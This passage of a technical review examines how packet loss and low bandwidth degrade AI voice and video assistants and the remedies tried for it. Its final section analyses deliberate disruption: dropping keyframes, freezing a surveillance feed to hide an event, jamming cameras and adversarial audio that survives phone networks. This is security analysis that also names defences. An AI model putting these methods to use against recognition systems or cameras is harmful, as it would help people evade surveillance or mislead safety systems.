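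DeViBench includes only questions that some model got wrong at 200 kilobits per second, so low accuracy at low bitrates is also inevitable. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this circularity accounted for part of their large gains. In 2026 they tested with a different model from the one that had filtered the questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers can use DeViBench accuracy to compare two ways of sending video, but not to estimate how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

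### What Artic gained

Wu and colleagues compared Artic with ordinary WebRTC on bandwidth traces from people walking and driving, choosing stretches where the bandwidth varied a lot. The paper's headline figures, a 15.12% gain in accuracy and a 135.31-millisecond cut in delay, come from separate tests with two kinds of congestion control, GCC and BBR.

| Congestion control | Gain in accuracy | Cut in average delay |
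|---|---|---|
| GCC | 15.1 percentage points | about 88 ms |
| BBR | 5.2 percentage points | 135 ms |

Both results are improvements, but no single set-up achieved both headline figures. With GCC, the average frame delay was 568 milliseconds for WebRTC and about 480 for Artic, which is still seven times the 68-millisecond budget. The delays were this long partly because the traces were difficult.

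With GCC, the controller alone cut the delay to 477 milliseconds but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points because it sent less detail. Adding the encoder raised accuracy by 19.4 points. In a separate test at a fixed 290 kilobits per second, the encoder raised accuracy from 39% to 60%.

The benefit for everyday questions is probably much smaller than these figures. If only 8% of a user's questions depended on fine detail, as in StreamingBench, a gain of 15 points on those would raise overall accuracy by about 1.2 points. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to read labels would gain far more. Artic raised the estimated cost of a call by 27%, from 31 to 40 US cents a minute, because the model has to produce the confidence scores and mark the regions.

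Nearly all of these results concern bitrate damage and queueing. The emulated link had a queue of 60 packets and discarded any that did not fit, so some packets were probably lost, but the results do not isolate the effect of that loss.

### Reading a title over a slow link

Xu and colleagues tested how commercial video assistants behave as bandwidth falls. They held a phone 30 centimetres from a printed page and asked each assistant to read a paper's title in 12-point type. They then lowered the bandwidth in steps of 100 kilobits per second. For comparison, two people tried to read the same title over a WhatsApp video call.

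Gemini could read the title at 300 kilobits per second, while the two people needed 700. Doubao needed 800 just to keep the video running, and Grok could not read the title at any bitrate. WhatsApp still carried a picture at 100 kilobits per second, but nobody could read the title in it. Most of the assistants could read the title until the connection became too poor for them to work at all.

Xu and colleagues conclude that, within the range where they work, AI assistants see better than people at low bitrates. But Gemini may have done well mainly because it sends fewer, better pictures than a video call does. It sends about one frame per second, so 300 kilobits per second allows up to 37 kilobytes per frame. A call at 700 kilobits per second and 15 frames per second allows about 6 kilobytes per frame, though a page held still can sharpen over successive frames, which narrows the gap.

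The test cannot fully separate the effects of a coarse picture from those of missing data. If an app keeps sending faster than the link allows, the queue overflows and packets are lost. An app that stopped at 800 kilobits per second may have done so because of lost packets, long before its picture became unreadable.

Even on a good connection, assistants answer fewer questions correctly in live use than in benchmark tests, so a wrong answer on a poor connection is not necessarily caused by the network. Xu and colleagues played StreamingBench videos to ChatGPT over fast Wi-Fi. It scored 53% on questions about the current scene, while the same underlying model, GPT-4o, had scored about 74% in the original benchmark. They attribute the drop to the app processing fewer frames and remembering less. Part of the drop may also come from the question format, because they replaced multiple-choice questions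 with open ones, which rules out lucky guesses.

Visual memory could help an assistant through a short interruption, and the apps differed greatly in how long they remembered what they had seen. ChatGPT could answer questions about something it had seen more than ten minutes earlier, Gemini after seven to eight minutes, and Doubao after 30 to 60 seconds. Yuanbao used only the current picture. Grok usually remembered nothing, but when the screen went blank it could recall events from up to ten seconds before. A blank screen is a fair substitute for lost video, though Xu and colleagues did not cut the connection.

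### Blocked and throttled voice calls

Cheng and colleagues cut the connection during voice calls with six apps. While the assistant was speaking, they blocked all traffic between the phone and the server it was using. If the app switched to another server, they blocked that one too. They removed the block once the call had failed.

| App | Backup servers | Time to switch | After the block ended |
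|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2 | 1.2 s | Resumed in 1.1 s |
| Instagram | 1 | 4.0 s | Resumed in 1.2 s |
| Messenger | 1 | 4.0 s | Resumed in 1.2 s |
| Copilot | none | – | New conversation after 1.7 or 4.2 s |
| Gemini | none | – | New session after the user tapped "try again" |
| ChatGPT | none | – | Did not recover |

WhatsApp switched fastest because it had connected to its backup servers at the start of the call. Instagram and Messenger had to set up a new connection first. Copilot took 1.7 seconds to recover when it returned to the original server and 4.2 seconds when it chose a new one, and the earlier conversation was lost in both cases.

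Cheng and colleagues link Copilot's loss of context to TCP, which needs a continuous connection, whereas Meta's three apps use UDP and can start sending again. The transport protocol can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also uses UDP and did not recover.

The time to switch shows how an app handles a failed server. A phone that loses its signal in a tunnel can't reach the backup servers either, so the last column is the better guide for that case. Cheng and colleagues interrupted the assistant's answer. They did not test what happens when the connection fails during the user's question, when an app may resume smoothly but still have lost part of what the user said.

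They also throttled the bandwidth in each direction. None of the six apps switched to a lower bitrate, and all of them failed once the upload link became too slow. Meta's three apps were using about 50 kilobits per second, although Meta has developed a speech codec that can run at 6. Download speed could be the bottleneck for Copilot, because it sends long spoken replies in large bursts. It needed 1,500 kilobits per second to play them smoothly, while Gemini needed 300. Below those rates, playback lagged and then broke up, but this did not affect the audio the model received.

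### Packet loss in newer voice modes

The 2025 studies blocked or slowed the connection but did not set a packet loss rate. Agora, a company that sells real-time networking, set one in July 2026 when it compared voice modes in the ChatGPT app. It tested GPT-Live, a full-duplex mode (one that can listen while it speaks) that OpenAI had launched the day before, and the older Advanced Voice Mode, which waits for the user to finish before it responds. Agora played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, 30 times per condition, and measured the wait until the first sound of the reply.

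On a clean network, the median wait was about 1.1 seconds for GPT-Live and 1.3 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode. Losing 10% of the upload packets added 0.31 seconds to GPT-Live's wait and 2.45 seconds to Advanced Voice Mode's, bringing the latter to nearly three times its usual length. GPT-Live also held up better when Agora applied loss and an extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the download instead.

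Agora suggests three possible causes: GPT-Live's continuous processing of sound, differences in transport and concealment between the modes, and training on damaged audio. ChatGPT's voice calls used RTP in the 2025 tests, so lost packets should have left gaps rather than delays. The extra 2.4 seconds therefore suggests a problem after transport. Perhaps the older mode had trouble detecting when the speaker had finished, although Agora didn't test this.

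Agora measured the delay until the assistant's first words, so a short delay does not mean that the answer came quickly or was correct. GPT-Live sometimes says "let me check that" while another model works out the answer. Agora did not report whether either mode still understood the question under packet loss. It tested on one phone at one location and discloses a commercial interest in the subject. The gap between the two modes is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the exact delays may not apply elsewhere.

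*The Model in the Middle* (2026) examines the delivery of the assistant's speech back to the user. It tests a scheduling system called ConFLUX with MiniCPM-o-4.5, an open full-duplex model, over four emulated links of decreasing quality. With the standard software, pieces of speech lagged behind their intended playback time by 46 milliseconds on the best link and 94 on the worst. ConFLUX kept the lag below 10 milliseconds on all four links. It also improved initial responsiveness by 21.3% on the best link and 74.4% on the worst. The experiment was preliminary and measured timing rather than correctness. Because the links ranged from fast with little delay to severely constrained, the improvement can't be credited specifically to better handling of packet loss.

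## Can lost data be restored, or models trained to do without it?

Lost data can be restored exactly only if the network resends the packet or sends a spare copy in advance. Every later remedy estimates the missing part or helps the model work without it. For speech, a small network that repairs the recogniser's input has worked better than ordinary concealment. For video, training on damaged clips has regained very little accuracy, and sending a smaller picture worked much better in the one study that tried both.

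| Remedy | Where it acts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Resending | Network | At least one extra round trip of delay |
| Spare copies | Network | Up to twice the data, plus a wait for the copy |
| Concealment | Decoder | Little delay and no extra data, but it may insert a wrong sound |
| Adapter | Between decoder and model | Up to 1.6 more errors per hundred words on clean speech |
| Training on damaged data | Model | 4.9 points of clean accuracy in one video test |
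| Discarding bad input | Before the model | 11% of clean clips in the same study |

### Resending and spare copies

Resending a lost packet restores the data exactly, and at 5% loss it adds only about 5% to the traffic, but it takes time. Diener, Branets and colleagues (2024), in *The ICASSP 2024 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Grand Challenge*, describe resending as undesirable or even impossible in live calls, and *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks* rules it out for interactive speech. Ruling it out seems too strict for voice assistants, since a resend would add little to the waits of a second or more measured so far.

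With forward error correction, a sender can avoid the round trip by adding spare data about earlier frames to later packets. Diener and colleagues (2022) point out that this adds delay and puts more load on an already strained connection. If congestion caused the losses, the spare data can cause more of them.

Spare copies also work much less well against burst loss. Suppose each packet carries a full copy of the sound from k packets earlier. The receiver then misses a piece of sound only if it loses both packets. Under the Gilbert model, with loss rate L and switching probabilities p and r, that happens at a rate of

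L × (L + (1 − L) × (1 − p − r)ᵏ).

The table uses 5% loss and 20-millisecond packets. The last column assumes bursts of five packets on average.

| Copy arrives | Extra delay | Loss left, independent losses | Loss left, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 packet later | 20 ms | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 5 packets later | 100 ms | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| 10 packets later | 200 ms | 0.25% | 0.7% |

Sending a copy of each packet's data in the next packet recovers 95% of the lost data when packets are lost independently, but only a fifth when they are lost in bursts, because a burst usually takes out the copy too. Sending the copy later solves this but adds as much delay as a slow resend.

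Sending a full copy of the data doubles the bitrate, which may be acceptable for speech at a few tens of kilobits per second but hardly for video at 2,000. *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication* reduces this overhead for speech by using a compact description of the signal, which its codec already produces, as the backup. The receiver can use this description both to decode the packets that arrive and to fill the gaps.

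### Filling a gap in sound

Concealment needs no extra data. The oldest widely used method, described in *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment*, comes from a standard for G.711, a digital telephony codec. It repeats the recent waveform and gradually fades it out.

A receiver can fill a short gap in speech by repeating the sound just before it, because vowels are repetitive. The vocal cords of someone speaking at a pitch of 125 hertz open and close every 8 milliseconds, and the waveform looks much the same each time. The receiver copies the last complete cycle, lays copies end to end and blends the joins. A 20-millisecond gap needs two and a half copies. A listener may not notice a gap in the middle of a long vowel. But if the gap covers the "t" in "writing", the repeated vowel replaces the consonant.

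Codecs for mobile calls do something similar with compressed speech. According to Diener and colleagues, the decoder fills a gap by continuing the speech along its recent trend, then fading it to faint artificial noise. Newer codecs first classify the missing frame, for example as a vowel or as silence, and apply a different rule to each type. Even so, an earlier study they cite found that losing any packet during a voiced sound degraded almost all of that sound.

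Neural concealment replaces the fixed rules with a neural network trained on speech. Researchers blank out part of a clean recording, have the network predict the missing audio, and adjust the network to bring its prediction closer to the original. Some also train a second network to distinguish generated speech from recorded speech, and train the first to produce speech that the second classifies as recorded. This added training rewards speech that sounds real, whether or not it contains the right consonant. Google used a neural concealer in its Duo calling app and reported that users were more satisfied.

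A concealer normally works the same way for every caller. *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning* adapts it during the call by hiding some of the packets that arrived, training the concealer to predict them and then using it to fill the real gaps. In live use, the concealer can learn only from sound it has already played, so only later sound improves. The receiving device also has to do some training during the call. The concealer is still trained to match the original sound, and a closer match may not mean fewer wrong words.

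### The 2022 and 2024 challenges

Microsoft researchers ran two public contests for systems that could conceal lost audio in a live call. In both, systems had to process each piece of sound faster than real time on an ordinary quad-core processor and add no more than 20 milliseconds of delay. Bursts of loss lasted up to one second in the 2022 contest and up to three seconds in the 2024 contest, which also included many recordings chosen for their heavy loss.

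| Word accuracy | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged speech | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaps left unfilled | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Most accurate ranked entry | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Overall winner | 0.88 | 0.84 and 0.81 (tie) |

In 2022, the winner restored 2 of the 11 points of word accuracy lost to missing packets, or about 18%. It reversed much more of the drop in listeners' ratings, 55%. Listeners compared each recording with the original on a scale where 0 meant equally good and −3 meant much worse, and the winner raised the average from −1.23 to −0.55.

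Listener ratings and speech recognition accuracy diverged more in 2024. One of the two joint winners raised the overall listener rating from 2.37 to 3.49 (undamaged speech scored 4.01), but its word accuracy was two points lower than with the gaps left unfilled. Five of the eight ranked entries lowered word accuracy, one of them to 0.64, so a company that chose a concealer by listening to it could easily have made its transcripts worse.

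This is partly because of the time limit. A concealer can add at most 20 milliseconds of delay, so it has to fill most of a long gap before it can use any of the sound that follows. But the entry that listeners liked best in 2022 exceeded the limit and still gave no better word accuracy than leaving the gaps silent.

### Why better sound can give a worse transcript

In the earlier example, silence at the end of "fifteen" left odds of 2 to 1 for "fifty". Now suppose a concealer fills the gap with a smooth ending that resembles "fifty" ten times as closely as "fifteen". The odds become

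2 × 10 = 20, or 20 to 1 for the wrong word.

If the filler had resembled "fifteen" as closely, the odds would have been 5 to 1 in favor of the right word. Unlike silence, which makes the model choose from context, filler adds evidence that may be false.

*Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network* compares these effects in two sizes of Whisper on the 2022 challenge recordings. The concealer, tPLCnet, predicts each missing piece of sound from a short stretch before it. The figures are WER in percent.

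| How the gaps were treated | Whisper base | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filled with silence | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| Filled by tPLCnet | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| Repaired by the adaptation network | 18.1 | 14.2 |

The concealer helped the small recogniser and slightly harmed the large one. The base version probably handles abrupt silences badly, so almost any speech-like filler helps. Large-v2 already handles short silences well by using context, so it has less to gain from the filler, and a wrong sound can still cause errors.

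The harm to large-v2 was only 0.8 percentage points, and it may depend on the recordings. In tests on English spoken by native speakers of Mandarin, the same concealer reduced errors overall. Testing a concealer with the recogniser that will use it is therefore safer than assuming that concealment always helps or hurts.

Even a stronger generative system can produce clear speech with no obvious sign that some words are wrong. *UniPASE* restored recordings in which 40% to 100% of packets were missing. An automatic estimate of listener ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 1.36 to 4.29. The match between the restored and original speech sounds rose from 0.40 to 0.84, so the system recovered a good deal of real content. But the WER of the restored speech was still 21%, so about one word in five might be wrong.

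### An adapter in front of the recogniser

Dissen and colleagues trained a repair network to help the speech recogniser instead of a human listener. It corrects the damaged spectrogram before it goes into Whisper. The network has 7.5 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Whisper base and half a percent as many as large-v2.

Whisper itself stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change any of its parameters. For each damaged recording, the training software works out how a small change at each point of the spectrogram would affect Whisper's errors. It then adjusts only the adapter. The adapter learns to minimise

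loss = 0.1 × transcription loss + 0.9 × spectrogram difference.

The transcription loss depends on the probability Whisper gives to each correct piece of text. A probability of 0.9 produces a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 produces a loss of about 2.3. The second term is the average absolute difference between the repaired spectrogram and the original.

The spectrogram difference and the transcription loss correct each other's weaknesses, and using both gave the best results. The spectrogram difference alone treats an error in a vowel's loudness the same as an error that turns one consonant into another. The transcription loss alone reduced errors more, but training with it was sometimes unstable.

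Dissen and colleagues trained the adapter on 960 hours of English audiobooks with randomly silenced stretches, then tested it on French, German, Russian and Spanish. The table gives the average change in WER across the four languages, in percentage points, where a negative number means fewer errors.

| Sound missing | Whisper base | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| 5% | −1.4 | +0.2 |
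| 10% | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| 30% | −27.2 | −2.9 |
| 50% | −74.4 | −19.3 |

The adapter is clearly worthwhile for the base version at every tested loss rate. On clean speech, it raised the word error rate (WER) most in French, from 24.7% to 26.3%. An app could avoid that increase by bypassing the adapter whenever every packet has arrived.

For large-v2, the adapter helps only from about 10% loss. The paper's text reports an improvement at every loss rate in every language, but its table shows slightly more errors with the adapter at 5% loss in all four languages. Many connections lose less than 5%, so an app that uses large-v2 might work best if it turns the adapter on only when loss is high.

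The comparison with tPLCnet slightly favors the adapter, which works on the spectrogram of a whole utterance and can use sound from both sides of a gap, while tPLCnet has only the sound before it. This may account for part of the adapter's advantage, and a live captioning service would have to wait for the later sound to get the same benefit. Dissen and colleagues trained the adapter on gaps filled with silence. If a call receiver has already applied its own concealment, the adapter receives a kind of damage that was not in its training data.

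An adapter trained with Whisper base worked better on large-v2 than one trained with large-v2. The researchers suspect that the smaller recogniser gives a clearer training signal. The result suggests that a company could train one adapter cheaply and use it with several versions of a recogniser.

### Why retraining the recogniser damaged other languages

An alternative is to fine-tune the recogniser, which means continuing its training on damaged speech. Dissen and colleagues did this with Whisper base and the same English audiobooks. On undamaged Spanish, the WER rose from 10.3% to 89.5%. With 20% of the sound missing, the fine-tuned recogniser's WER was 91.1%, compared with 24.7% for the original recogniser and 13.2% with the adapter.

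Fine-tuning can change every parameter in the recogniser, including those it needs for Spanish. All the training speech was in English, so training didn't penalise the loss of other languages. The fine-tuned version improved on the audiobooks but became worse at recognising clean English from Mandarin speakers, so it had adapted to one style of speech as well as to one language. An adapter can degrade the input, but it leaves the recogniser unchanged, so the original can still be used without it.

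Retraining can still suit a single-purpose recogniser, as the Spanish telephone test showed for scattered losses. Mixing many languages and speaking styles into the training would probably have reduced the damage to Whisper, but would have needed far more data and computing power.

### Remedies for video

Chang and Fu tried several remedies with the same small action recognition model, 3D-ResNet18, on the short clips of HMDB51. The table compares accuracy in percent. For the smaller picture, they reduced the video's height from 240 to 96 pixels before sending it and trained the model on clean video of that size. The filter's figures count only the clips it accepted.

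| Link | No remedy | Smaller picture | Trained on damaged clips | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst link, 4.77% loss | 43.3 | 50.9 | 41.9 | 52.1 |
| Mobile, Mexico to California | 37.7 | 57.0 | 37.2 | 51.9 |
| Mobile, Brazil to Colombia | 43.7 | 56.5 | 42.9 | 60.4 |
| Wired, within India | 64.2 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 67.0 |
| Clean files | 64.8 | 61.4 | – | 68.8 |

In one study, researchers replaced each clean training clip with a damaged copy half the time. The damage came from the same link as in the test, but the resulting model still did worse than the ordinary model on all four links. The paper's text reports a gain of 0.7 points on the Mexican link, but its table shows a loss of 0.5.

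Training on packet loss alone did slightly better. Accuracy at 20% loss rose from 33.9% to 36.9%, a gain of 3.0 points and the largest in these tests. At 10% and 1% loss the gain was 0.4 points, which is about six clips in a test set of 1,530. Accuracy on clean video fell from 64.8% to 59.9%. If a service received only clean clips and clips with 20% loss, the retrained model would be the better choice only if more than 62% of them had 20% loss:

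4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 3.0) ≈ 0.62.

Training on clips from slow connections lowered accuracy at every bandwidth tested from 0.12 to 100 megabits per second. Slow connections cut off the end of a clip. If the action has not happened by then, training can't recover it and instead teaches the model to attach the action's label to frames that don't show it.

The smaller picture regained far more accuracy, because it needs less bandwidth and so loses fewer frames from the end. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the Mexican link but lowered it by 3.4 points on clean files. Artic's bitrate control uses the same idea. This approach suits broad actions such as running or eating better than tasks that depend on small details. Switching from H.264 to HEVC, a newer and more efficient codec, lowered accuracy on the Brazilian link from 43.7% to 28.1% with default settings, and the median clip there shrank from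 1.38 seconds to 0.07.

These results come from one small model and one small collection of clips. A larger model trained on a much larger amount of damaged video might learn more, particularly about smears that leave part of the action visible.

### Throwing out damaged clips

Comparing a video file's checksum before and after streaming doesn't reliably show damage, because streaming can change the file's format or frame rate without visibly changing the picture. When Chang and Fu made this comparison, every streamed video failed the check, even on good links.

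The filter in the table rejects a clip if the model's adjusted confidence in its best answer falls below a threshold. Chang and Fu set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean clips, but the filter rejected 168 of 1,530, or 11%.

Accuracy rose with the filter partly because it removed difficult clips, whether or not the network had damaged them. It rose even on clean files, from 64.8% to 68.8%. If every rejected clip counts as a failure, the clean result becomes

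68.8% × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 61%,

which is lower than without the filter. Filtering therefore makes sense when someone can resend a rejected clip or check it by hand. A live assistant could ask the user to hold the camera still and try again, but a safety camera may get only one view of an event.

### Ignoring fine detail

*RobustFormer* never trains on damaged video. It uses a wavelet transform to separate a video's coarse structure from its fine detail. In one version, the model discards the fine detail when it first encodes the video. Some versions also leave it out when computing which parts of the video are related. Random speckles are mostly fine detail, so discarding it should remove much of the noise.

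On Kinetics-400, the wavelet-based versions had a mean relative robustness of 0.86 to 0.87, compared with 0.86 for VideoMAE, a similar model without wavelets, and 0.91 for MViT, an older transformer. These averages cover noise, blur, compression, camera movement and disturbed frame order, but not packet loss.

The researchers tested simulated packet loss separately and report a clear advantage on UCF101. But the supplement to *RobustFormer* shows that the damage was mild. Structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures, stayed above 0.92 at all five levels of severity, and level 4 changed the picture less than level 3 did. A smear from a damaged keyframe is also large and coarse, so a method that discards fine detail would probably leave much of it in place.

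### Repairing damaged video

A repair model can restore part of a picture using information from other frames. If a smear covers a parked car for half a second, the frames before and after still show the car. The repair is much less certain if something happened entirely behind the smear.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Bitstream-Corrupted Video Restoration* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to restore H.264 videos damaged in the same way as the 2023 dataset by Liu and colleagues. The contest had 153 registered participants, and seven teams completed the final test. The winner scored 33.6 decibels on PSNR, the runner-up 32.9 and the third team 27.9. The winner's average squared pixel error was therefore about a quarter of the third team's.

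The winning system first filled the damaged areas, then used neighbouring frames to make the result consistent over time, and finally sharpened each frame. The runner-up built its system on Wan2.1, a video generation model, and its results scored closest to the originals on an automatic measure of perceived similarity.

The contest task was easier than repairing video on a real connection. Every team received a map of the damaged areas, which the organisers had made by comparing each damaged video with its original. A receiver has no original, although it could estimate a rough map from the missing packets and how later frames depend on them. The organisers also set no limit on model size or running time. They ranked the results by picture quality and did not test whether the repairs helped a recognition model answer more questions correctly.

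### When the missing detail is invented

The organisers say modern systems can "hallucinate" missing data, but that recovering text accurately is one of the main remaining difficulties. For a model that has to read the text, a convincing repair can be worse than a smear. A smeared licence plate looks unreadable, but if the repair model replaces it with six sharp, incorrect characters, the recognition model can read them perfectly and identify the wrong car.

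Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Generative Transmission* and make generation the normal way to send video. The sender transmits a compact description of each short clip, and a generative model at the receiver produces the pictures from it. During training, they randomly removed parts of the description so that the model would learn to work without them.

They scored the output with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. Lower is better.

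| Description data lost | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.175 | 0.182 | 0.203 | 0.330 |

The pictures changed little by this measure at up to 30% loss. They changed more than four times as much between 30% and 50% loss as over the first 30%, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as smooth. The video used about 0.01 bits per pixel, or roughly 280 kilobits per second at a height of 720 pixels and 30 frames per second. But in a separate test on 100 decoding jobs, generating the video took 62 seconds on average, or 41 when the receiver could reuse earlier work, and both are too slow for a conversation.

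LPIPS has the same weakness as listener ratings of speech, because changing one digit on a road sign hardly affects the score. The system also keeps a memory of earlier clips so that the sender doesn't have to describe a static background again. If the lost data describes a child stepping into the road, the generator might draw the empty road stored in memory. Chen and colleagues measured only visual similarity, so their results don't show how often such errors occur.

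A receiver could reduce this risk by sending the model a map of the generated areas along with the picture. The model would have to give those areas less weight, and current video models don't reliably do this with poor frames.

### Models that trust bad frames

A video language model usually treats all its frames as equally reliable, even if some are badly degraded. *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (He, Choi and Yoon, 2026) calls this the Blind Trust Problem. In one of the paper's examples, a standard model gave the number plate of a car that had run a red light as "B8C-394", relying partly on blurred and blocked frames. The real number, "B-7742-XK", was legible in other frames of the same video.

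The accuracy drops of 15 to 30 percentage points that the abstract cites for leading models come from earlier benchmarks. The researchers' own tests show smaller drops. They used questions about city videos and five kinds of damage: motion blur, random noise, glare, blocked views and low light. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for damaged video are averages over the five kinds.

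| Model | Clean | Damaged | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 32.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 38.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9 | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| Video-R1 (Qwen3) | 52.0 | 48.5 | 3.5 |
| Robust-TO (Qwen3) | 57.3 | 54.3 | 3.0 |

Robust-TO is their remedy. It first gives each frame a damage score d, the average of separate scores for blur, abnormal brightness and blocked areas. It then ranks the frames by

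(1 − d) × relevance to the question

and keeps between four and twelve of them. Separate tools detect objects, follow movement or read text in those frames. Each tool reports its result with a confidence, which the system multiplies by the reliability of the worst third of the frames the tool used. If a text reader is 90% confident but those frames score only 0.5 for reliability, the combined confidence is 0.45. The final answer relies mainly on the results with high combined confidence.

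Robust-TO was the most accurate system on both damaged and clean video. Damage reduced its accuracy by only half a point less than it reduced that of Video-R1, another trained system built on a Qwen3 model, so most of Robust-TO's advantage came from answering better in general. It was also slow, with one version taking about 158 seconds per question.

### Would the frame scores detect packet damage?

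He and colleagues did not test packet loss, and their frame scores would probably miss much of the damage it causes.

- **Blocky patches.** The blur score is low when a frame contains sharp changes in brightness. The edges of displaced blocks are sharp, so a damaged frame could score as clearer than an intact one. The score for blocked areas looks for regions without edges and could make the same mistake.
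- **Smears.** A large, smooth smear removes edges, so the scores could detect it. A small one over a hand would barely change an average taken over the whole frame.
- **Frozen pictures.** A repeated copy of a good frame gets the same good score as the original. Several copies could even take the places of frames that show something new.
- **Missing frames.** The system has nothing to score, and it would not know that part of the event is absent.
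- **Repaired or generated pictures.** These look clean, so the scores would rate them as reliable.

The scores are also relative, because Robust-TO rescales each component between the best and worst frames within a video. If every frame is badly smeared, the least smeared one still gets a good score, and the system cannot directly detect that the whole video is poor.

The general method could still be useful with different information. A receiver can identify missing packets from gaps in the sequence numbers, and a decoder can track which later frames depend on them. Together they could produce a reliability score for each part of each frame, without judging the damage from its appearance. For sound, the same record would show which 20-millisecond pieces are filler. Multiplying a tool's confidence by this score would lower it where the data is damaged, including where concealment has hidden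 the damage. The record would add very little data, but the services that pass media to the model would have to keep it instead of discarding it.

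## Can someone cause errors on purpose by dropping, delaying or altering data?

Researchers have misled video models in several experiments. They made Google's video-labelling service describe a film about animals as one about a car, used a frozen picture to hide an event from a surveillance model, and caused a crash in a driving simulator by passing off old sensor data as new. The real incidents on record are much simpler and involve burglars jamming wireless cameras. No one appears to have published an experiment that changed a transcript by dropping chosen packets from a call.

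What an attacker can do depends mainly on their position.

| Position | What they control | What they don't control |
|---|---|---|
| Can only drop or delay encrypted traffic | When data goes missing and for how long | What the stream contains, and what fills the gap |
| Can alter an unprotected stream | Every picture, sound and timestamp that passes through | Data that takes another route, such as a second sensor's |
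| Supplies the content | The whole recording before it is sent | The model and its choice of frames, although tests may reveal that choice |

### Why a low average loss rate gives no protection

A test at 1% packet loss averages a model's accuracy over many random loss patterns, but an attacker needs only one pattern that causes the desired error. The average can be high even if some patterns reduce accuracy to zero.

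Take a ten-minute call sent in 20-millisecond packets. The word "not" lasts about 200 milliseconds, so it fills ten packets out of 30,000:

10 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 0.033%.

A single 200-millisecond gap at a random moment in a call has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of covering at least half of one particular "not." Someone who could choose the moment could cover the word with just one gap, and the call's loss statistics would still look excellent.

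For video, take a two-minute clip at 30 frames per second, with ten packets per frame and a keyframe every 30 frames. It has 36,000 packets and 120 keyframes. Losing one packet from each keyframe is a loss rate of

120 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 0.33%.

Dropping packets so that every keyframe is damaged would leave no frame undamaged unless the sender resent the packets, because the damage spreads to the frames that depend on each keyframe. Random, independent losses at the same rate would leave about 62% of frames undamaged.

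A model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from the same clip uses only 0.44% of its 3,600 frames. Dropping just those 16 would probably change the model's input very little, because a receiver usually covers a missing frame by repeating the previous one, which is a thirtieth of a second older and shows almost the same scene. To hide an event this way, an attacker would have to keep the picture frozen for as long as the event lasted. Sparse sampling is much more useful to someone who supplies the video and can place material between the sampled frames.

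### Blocking encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their size or timing. *Visor* (2020), a design for private video analysis in the cloud, warns that someone watching the network can see how much data each frame takes. An observer could probably recognise keyframes by their size. To prevent this, Visor pads the video with dummy data and encodes every frame as a keyframe. This uses more bandwidth, which could cause losses on a slow connection.

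Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) studied what happens when someone disrupts a security camera's Wi-Fi in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*. The video from their test camera first became slow or coarse, then froze, then fast-forwarded to the present when the connection returned. They imitated these effects on two standard collections of surveillance video and used the altered video to test three models that detect unusual events.

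The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen abnormal frame as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. A disturbance of about 17 seconds lowered the best detector's AUC from 0.89 to 0.77. The weakest result fell from 0.73 to 0.55, close to guessing.

Two of the detectors predict the next frame and raise an alarm if the real one differs too much. Slow motion and fast-forwarding cause false alarms because they make the prediction worse, but a frozen picture causes none because it is easy to predict. In one test video, a long freeze during an unusual event removed the signal that would have revealed it.

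The experiment does not show that a burglar could reliably fool a working system. Mumcu and colleagues observed the disruption on one camera, imitated it on stored videos, and gave only one example of a hidden event. An attacker would also have to time the freeze correctly, and the fast-forward afterwards could set off an alarm. A simple defence is to treat a feed with no new frames as a fault that needs attention, regardless of the model's output.

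Los Angeles police warned residents about burglars who jam wireless cameras and alarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *LAPD warns residents after spike in burglaries using Wi-Fi jammers*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) also noted the practice in *Burglars Using Wi-Fi Jammers to Disable Security Cameras*, and a reader of his blog recommended combining wired and wireless cameras. These incidents involve cameras that stopped working, not recognition models that gave wrong answers.

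### Removing a word from a call

Deleting a chosen word from an encrypted call is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because the attacker can't read the words in the packets. Even an attacker listening in the same room would recognise "not" only after most of its packets had been sent. The word would be easier to predict if the speaker were reading from a known script. Over TCP, an attacker can delay the sentence or break the connection, but cannot remove one word from the middle unnoticed, because TCP resends lost data.

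Most related work on speech is about attacks that alter the sound, where packet loss is an obstacle for the attacker. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) describes small changes to a recording that mislead speech recognisers and voice identification systems. The changes still worked after the sound crossed a mobile phone network, with its compression, jitter and packet loss. The method was intended for dissidents trying to evade automated surveillance of phone calls.

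*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) concerns impersonation over the telephone. It lists codecs, packet loss and jitter as the three main difficulties, and describes packet loss of up to 2% as normal. An attacker who relies on a delicate pattern in the sound has to design it to survive that loss. In both studies, the attacker supplied the sound and the network damaged it at random, so neither measures what an attacker could do by choosing which packets to drop.

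### Why authentication stops alteration but not dropping

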